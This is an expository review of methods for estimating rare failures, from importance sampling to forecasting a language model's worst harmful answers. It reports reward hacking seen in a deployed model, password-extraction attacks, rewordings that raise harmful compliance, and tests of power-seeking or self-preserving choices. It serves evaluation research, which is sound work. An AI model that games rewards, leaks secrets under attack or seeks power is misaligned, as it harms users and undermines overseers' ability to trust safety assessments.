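A developer can estimate how likely a rare failure is by running the system many times and counting failures, instead of relying on a model's estimate. If runs fail independently with probability p, the share of failures in N runs has a relative standard error of about 1/√(Np). Reducing this error to 10% takes about 100/p runs, which is 10 billion runs for a failure with a one-in-100-million chance.

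Road tests also need a very large sample to measure a rare failure rate. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, cite a rate of about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles for human drivers, which must refer to fatal accidents. If a self-driving car had a similar rate, measuring it to within 10% would take about 6.7 billion miles.

To estimate the risk of rare failures, developers make those failures more common in the test than in real use, then correct the estimate for the difference. This can save an enormous number of runs, but the estimate can be far too low and still look very precise.

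### Importance sampling

The standard method of this kind is importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a distribution with more failures and gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the input in real use / probability of the input in the test

estimate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of runs

If the test makes an input 50 times as common as it really is, the tester counts a failure on that input as 1/50 of a failure, and a run without a failure as 0. The estimated failure rate is the average of these values over all runs. It is right on average as long as the test can produce every input that causes a failure. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the values divided by the square root of the number of runs.

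Suppose a system's input follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails when the input is above 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. The tester draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 3 instead, so half the runs fail. To correct for the change of distribution, the tester weights each failure at input x by exp(4.5 − 3x), which is about 1/90 at x = 3. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is less than 2% of the estimate. Plain simulation would need about 2.2 million runs to be as precise.

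### Failures that the test never reaches

If the system also fails when the input is below −3.2, the true failure probability rises by 0.00069 to 0.00204. A tester who doesn't know about these failures and still samples around 3 will draw an input below −3.2 about once in 3.5 billion runs. The tester will almost certainly report 0.00135, with a 95% interval from 0.00130 to 0.00140. The true value is 28 reported standard errors above that estimate.

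The table compares three ways to use 10,000 runs:

| Where the inputs come from | Typical estimate | Typical reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 0.0020 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |
| Around 3 | 0.00135 | 0.000025 | 0.58 |
| Half around 3, half around −3.2 | 0.00204 | 0.000040 | 0.000040 |

The reported standard error doesn't reveal the problem because it is calculated from the observed results, which don't include the missed failures. The true standard error is huge because a single run below −3.2 would have a weight of at least 1.3 million and would add more than 130 to the estimated probability. About three tests in a million give such an impossible estimate, and these few raise the average over all tests to exactly 0.00204. The method is therefore unbiased, but nearly every test gives an estimate that is a third too low. Doubling the number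 of runs only narrows the interval around that wrong value.

A simple check is to add plain runs. Ten thousand of them would include about seven failures below −3.2 on average, and the chance of seeing none is 0.1%. But this works only if the missed failures are fairly common. If the limits were 5 and −5.2, the missed failures would still make up a quarter of the risk, but 10,000 plain runs would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one.

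### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues describe this danger for AI systems too complex for anyone to locate all the failures. They proved that it gets worse as failures get rarer. In examples like the one above, the true relative error grows exponentially as the limits move outward, while the reported error grows only slowly.

Automated searches can have the same problem. The cross-entropy method repeatedly moves the sampling distribution toward the failures found so far. Splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. Arief and colleagues tried both on a problem with two inputs and two separate groups of failures. A cross-entropy search with one bell curve found only one group. Its estimate was about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30%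 to 40% too low. The cross-entropy search did well with two bell curves, but a tester usually doesn't know how many to use.

Their own method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, estimates an upper bound on the failure probability:

1. Run the system on inputs from any search method and record which ones fail.
2. Train a neural network to separate failing inputs from safe ones.
3. Adjust the network's cut-off until it calls an input safe only if some input that passed the test was at least as extreme in every respect.
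4. Find the most likely input in each part of the network's failure region, called a dominating point, and use importance sampling around all of these points.

The third step assumes that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a success. For example, if a car stays safe when the car ahead brakes hard twice, it must also stay safe when the car ahead brakes more gently both times. Under this assumption, the network's failure region contains every real failure, so the region's probability is at least the true probability of failure. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

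To avoid missing part of the failure region, the fourth step uses an optimizer to find the region's most likely point. It then sets aside the part that sampling around this point covers well and repeats the search on the rest until nothing is left. In the example with limits at 3 and −3.2, the search would find both. With enough runs, the final estimate is unlikely to be much below the true probability.

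Arief and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The car in front changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gave 15 random inputs. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Splitting and the one-curve cross-entropy search gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher estimates, which might also have been too low.

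The neural network made the bound much easier to compute. A boundary built directly from the tested safe inputs was jagged and had 5,644 dominating points, compared with 42 for the network. The method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, with a relative error of about 1%. The authors estimated that plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

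That 1% is the precision of the estimated bound, not its distance from the true crash rate. The simulated car used a standard formula for keeping a safe distance, not a learned system. Plots of the crashes for pairs of inputs supported the assumption about extreme conditions. That assumption is plausible for such a formula but much less so for a learned driver, which might handle an emergency stop well but misread an unusual, gentle one. If such failures lie among the inputs that the method treats as safe, its upper bound can be too low, and the paper gives no guarantee for these cases.

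An extended version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), covers more input distributions, though only ones with light tails. It also adds a harder test, in which a system with five inputs fails whenever they fall outside a sphere. The probability of failure is about 1.2 in 100 million, and every point on the sphere is a dominating point. Cross-entropy searches with 25, 50 and 75 bell curves all underestimated this probability, with small reported errors, while the new method's upper bounds were valid. In another test, its bounds were up to 2.5 times the true probability.

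In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai and Huang (2021) argue that finding every dominating point may be unnecessary. Suppose the system fails above 3 or below −6. The failures below −6 make up less than a millionth of the risk, so a test that samples only around 3 gives almost exactly the right answer. But with 10,000 runs its true standard error is about 25 times the failure probability, so the test fails the usual variance-based criterion. Bai and Huang propose judging a method by how likely its estimate is to be close to the truth. They show that, by this standard, covering the most significant dominating points is enough as failures become ever rarer.

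This correction is sensible, especially for problems with thousands of dominating points, but a tester still has to know that the missed failures are minor. The result also describes a limit that a real problem may be far from. With failure thresholds at 6 and −6.4, failures below the lower threshold make up only 7% of the risk, but with thresholds at 3 and −3.2 they make up a third.

### Searching or extrapolating in language models

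*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with an approach that doesn't need to find any failures. The tests used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token. The true probability, estimated from about 4.3 billion plain runs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs.

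Two of the methods used importance sampling, which favoured inputs that raised the target token's score. One chose each input token independently, and the other took combinations of tokens into account. The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs. One fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other split the model's internal state into two parts and combined every observed value of one part with every observed value of the other. This produced 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,000 real ones, but the method assumed that the two parts were independent.

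With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, the error score was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The average scores were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
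| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but many of its estimates were exactly zero because the search had found no input that produced the token. This was its most serious failure, and the scores don't show it. A zero would make the error score infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer with a real system wouldn't have those probabilities.

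Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation from recombined states avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. In Wu and Hilton's tests, this method stopped improving with more samples while it was still worse than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the problem.

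Parulekar and Liu also tested a version of splitting that moves through the model's internal states instead of its inputs. When their score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on two of the models and tied with recombined states on the third. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombined states did better because most of that method's errors were overestimates. The new method relies on a fitted distribution of internal states, and some of its estimates were far too low because the tail of that distribution was wrong.

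The comparison is also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of about 48%. By the 100/p rule, reducing this to 10% would take 100 billion runs.

A developer who gets an estimate of zero can at least see that the search failed. A search that finds one cause of a failure and misses another is more dangerous, because its estimate is too low but still plausible. Extrapolation can in principle cover causes that no search would find. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

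### Rare harmful answers to a fixed question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply on a later try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five fairly small open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing tokens partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

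Ten thousand answers per request is too many for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that was more likely to comply, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

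The reference estimates are too noisy to confirm this for low probabilities. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 answers from plain sampling contain one harmful answer on average, but 37% of the time they contain none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. At this probability, the remaining reference estimates are therefore about 58% too high on average, so a correct estimate would look too low. The comparison is more convincing for probabilities of 1 in 100 or higher.

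The altered copy can also miss a region, for instance if it readily gives one kind of harmful answer but rarely gives another kind that the original model sometimes produces. The authors choose the copy with a version of the cross-entropy method, which learns only from the harmful answers it has already found. They can mix some of the original model's behaviour back in so that the test can produce any answer the original could, but some of those answers may still be too unlikely to appear, as inputs below −3.2 were in the test centred on 3. If half the probability at each token comes from the original model, the weight of a 100-token answer can still be as high as 2^100, which is too high a limit to be useful in practice.

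For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of plain sampling. The model may be extremely safe on that request, or the altered copy may have given only harmful answers that the original would almost never give.

Another model decided which answers were harmful, and its errors can push the estimate either way. If it misses a certain kind of harm, the estimate leaves that harm out. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the original model's harmless answers, a true risk of 1 in 10,000 will look 11 times as high.

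Even a perfect estimate applies only to the exact wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 of the requests 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. This often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for one request rose from zero to 14% when it was reworded.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), but fresh answers from the unaltered models confirmed that rewording a request changed the risk. In a test on 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. A developer who tests only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, even if every estimate is accurate. Estimating the risk from untested wordings requires extrapolating from the highest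 results in the test.

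## Can the worst failures of a deployed AI system be forecast from a small test?

Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about 100. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to explain why a safety assessment may have to estimate failures that nobody has observed.

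The most direct approach is to rehearse the deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing what the developer intended). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as which tools the model could use. Without those differences,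 the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Researchers can count only the failures that occur during a test. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, which is 3,000 times the rate of the failure in the example. Estimating the rate of failures much rarer than that threshold requires extrapolation.

### A line through the highest scores

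Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from how close each test prompt came to causing a failure. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test prompt, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often tiny but not zero, so it is informative even if no answer in the test fails.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
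3. Rank the scores. With m test prompts, treat the i-th highest score as one that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts would exceed.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share) = a × score + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the tenth riskiest has a chance of 1 in 100 million, and the scores in between lie on a line. The forecast is then:

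| Share of prompts with a higher score | Probability of a harmful answer | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |

Each time prompts become ten times rarer, the score rises by 0.69, which is equivalent to taking the square root of the failure probability. A developer who ran each test prompt once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the worst of a million prompts has a forecast 32% chance of causing one.

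The same line gives the share of prompts whose risk is above any chosen level. Here, one prompt in 100,000 has at least a 10% chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky, because small risks add up over many prompts.

A straight line amounts to an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with its shape parameter fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's training loss falls with more training. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

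### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, asking for harmful information. They calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer each prompt with one specific harmful sentence. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

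The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

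It is better for a forecast to be too high than too low, and this one was too low less often than the simpler method, which was too low 72% of the time. But a developer who relied on it would still have underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for using the highest value in the test as the forecast. The higher probabilities in this experiment probably explain part of the improvement, because they left less room for large errors.

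The researchers also tested whether a developer's standing instructions to a model could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the forecasts had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases, the average error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the simpler method.

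In all these experiments, the deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test and drew on the same population of prompts. Going from a million prompts to ten billion is a 10,000-fold extrapolation, and real users change what they ask. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these limits and also note that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of this method into parts:

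forecast score − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − gap from missing kinds

The noise would be there even if the tail were perfectly straight, because a test set is a random sample. The method is also biased. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 score, but the true rarity of that score, averaged on a log scale, is about 1 in 1,800. The other top scores are misplaced in the same direction by less, so the line is too high and rises too fast. Fitting ln(share) to the scores, instead of the scores to ln(share), makes the line rise even faster.

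With ten scores and a deployment 20 times the size of the test, the average forecast on a straight tail matches the value expected for a deployment nearly three times as large as the actual one. By Schwarzer and Niekum's formula, this factor grows to about 20 for the 10,000-fold extrapolation in the opening example. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues remark that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The average forecast can instead be too low when the line uses many more scores and the extrapolation is short. Better estimates of each score's rarity can remove the bias, but not the random part of the noise.

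Curvature makes the straight-line forecast too high if the scores level off toward a maximum, and too low if the tail is heavier than exponential, because the scores then climb faster and faster.

A missing kind of input always pushes the forecast down. Suppose a special kind of prompt makes up a share ε of all prompts and is much riskier than the rest. The chance that it is absent from m test prompts but present among n deployment prompts is:

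(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^n]

In the opening example this is 99%. Even if the line fits the ordinary prompts well, it then describes only those prompts. The same problem occurs when importance sampling never reaches a second failure region.

### Offensive replies from eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They used 44 test prompts, repeated each forecast 200 times with different random prompts, and took the median error.

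For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These factors come from the worst size for each model, so they are less typical than they look, and 44 prompts is a very small test. Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed a closely related score for one of the models on a broader set of flagged prompts, with deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. With 5,000 test prompts, it was too high for four of the five scores they tried, including the length and toxicity of text. So a developer can't assume that the method errs on the safe side,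 or correct it with one standard factor.

### Training the model to match the forecast

No forecaster can predict the scores of rare inputs if common inputs carry no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. The training pushes each score only toward lower risk, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's normal behaviour.

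The first setting is a password game. A language model is told never to reveal a password, and each prompt tries to extract it. Attacks that an optimizer had tuned against the model made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The second is a gridworld where an agent has to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords and layouts. Recalibration corrects the forecasts with a straight-line adjustment learned from the training sets.

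| Training | Password game | Password game, recalibrated | Gridworld | Gridworld, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | below 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Direct risk reduction | below 6 | below 6 | 15 | 26 |
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | about 75 | 14 | 52 |

In the password game, the typical forecast error fell from 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. But both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At probabilities that low, an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly affect a decision to release the model, so the more accurate forecast has little practical value here. A clearer advantage is that the model still answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while the models trained directly to reduce risk answered between 0 and 9.

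In the gridworld, direct risk reduction improved the uncorrected forecast as much as the new training did. After recalibration, the new training gave the better forecast. It also reduced the agent's worst shortfall by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct risk reduction.

Much of the gain in forecast accuracy can come from compressing the tail. If training halves the distances between all the log-probabilities, the squared error falls by a factor of four even though the tail is no straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to remove the effect of compression, the error was five times larger than before training. They don't treat the rescaled error as a definitive measure, and an accurate forecast of a compressed tail is still accurate, but the increase shows that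 the method had mostly made the risks smaller and more alike.

They therefore developed a gentler version that limits both compression and other changes to the model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, and most of the improvement remained after rescaling. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts. The models also answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. These results are less dramatic than the earlier ones, but they are better evidence that training can straighten a tail.

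### Kinds of input that training never contained

The final evaluation used passwords that were new to the model but kinds of attack it had seen in training. Training had included optimized attacks on other passwords, so the model could learn to resist such attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a shift in which each test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and each deployment contained the others. Training still reduced the squared error by a factor of about 59, but as they point out, this does not test an unforeseen shift, because the deployment sets used in training contained the same kinds of prompt as those in the final evaluation.

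The method gives no assurance about a kind of input that is absent from both the training sets and the test, because the training loss can't include errors on it. If a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 100 million, a training set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no examples of it. The developer would have to find examples before training against it, and forecasting was meant to avoid that difficulty.

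The training might make the model safer against unfamiliar attacks too, but none of the experiments tested this. It might also make the remaining danger harder to notice, because the forecast would look accurate on every kind of input the developer could check.

Evidence that the test population closely resembles the deployment population is not enough to forecast the worst failures either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two populations can be almost identical by two common overall measures and still have very different worst scores in a large enough deployment. Their proof adds a rare, high-risk kind of input that makes up 2/n of a deployment of n inputs. As n grows, these inputs change the overall distribution less and less but still determine the worst score.

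### When the forecast becomes a training target

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum removed the rule that scores could only push the model toward lower risk in an early version of the password game, the squared error of the forecasts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum's first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts failed in a different way. Forecast accuracy improved in all 12 runs, and the highest probability of an offensive first word fell by an average of 47 to 83 orders of magnitude, depending on model size. But the models had stopped giving normal replies. In the runs they checked, none of 16 ordinary prompts got a usable answer, and most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour measured a different part of the output,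 so it did not detect the collapse. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method.

A model could also learn to put the harmful content in a part of the reply that the score doesn't cover. The password score covers only the first token, so Schwarzer and Niekum searched 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 in which it first appeared after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it. This is good evidence against frequent late leaks, but even if the replies were independent, it would only rule out rates above about 1 in 2,700.

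The improvement also carried over to five forecasting methods not used in training, so the model had not just adapted to a single method. But all five used the same risk score, so the forecast can remain informative about the score after training even if the score becomes a worse guide to harm. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. Like fresh data on a chosen policy, these checks lose their value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes them.

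### What an interval would have to include

Neither team puts an interval around its forecasts, but their results show how wide one would have to be. In the worked example, suppose the deployment has 20,000 prompts, 20 times as many as the test. If the tail is exactly straight, the worst prompt should have about a 2.4% chance of a harmful answer. By Schwarzer and Niekum's calculations, the typical error from noise alone is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. An error that large would change the 2.4% forecast to 24% if it were upward, or to 1 in 19,000 if it were downward. A better formula that used only the ten highest scores could reduce the mean squared error by at most about half. Part of the remaining error comes from chance in which prompts the deployment contains.

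An interval would also have to allow for curvature, because a straight line assumes that the tail's shape parameter is zero, and ten scores are weak evidence for that. By the formula from Carl and colleagues, the standard error of a shape parameter estimated from ten values is about 0.3. If the starting point and scale stay the same, moving the shape parameter by one standard error changes the forecast for the worst of 20,000 prompts from 2.4% to either 0.02% or 74%, depending on the direction.

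The scores also contain errors. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true risk of 1%, and a developer estimates each risk from 100 answers. The ten highest estimates will usually be 4% or more by chance. A line through them would typically forecast a risk of more than 10% for the worst of a million prompts. If failures were rarer, most estimates would be zero, and zero has no finite score. More efficient estimates of each risk would help, and Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for new requests from their importance-sampling estimates. But more efficient estimates would not correct mistakes by the model that judges the answers.

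Kinds of input missing from the test are the hardest to account for. If a kind is absent from a million random test prompts, the developer can be 95% confident only that it makes up less than about 3 in a million of all prompts. Up to about 30,000 of ten billion prompts could still be of that kind, and the model might fail on every one. Without an assumption about untested kinds, the upper end of the interval for the failure rate on the worst prompt is 100%.

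Past forecasts can help by showing how large the errors were in real deployments, including errors from kinds of input that the tests missed. But each deployment provides only one error for the worst prompt. With four past deployments, the number Williams and colleagues studied, split conformal prediction could give a finite correction only up to the 80% level. Even that would require the next deployment to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the models and their users keep changing.

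A more useful report might give an interval that assumes no new kinds of input, along with a separate probability that this assumption is wrong. Suppose the worst risk has a 2% chance of exceeding the interval's upper limit if the assumption holds, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the test missed a dangerous kind of input. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the total chance of exceeding the limit could be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%. Most of that comes from the developer's 10% estimate, which the developer can't get from the test scores.
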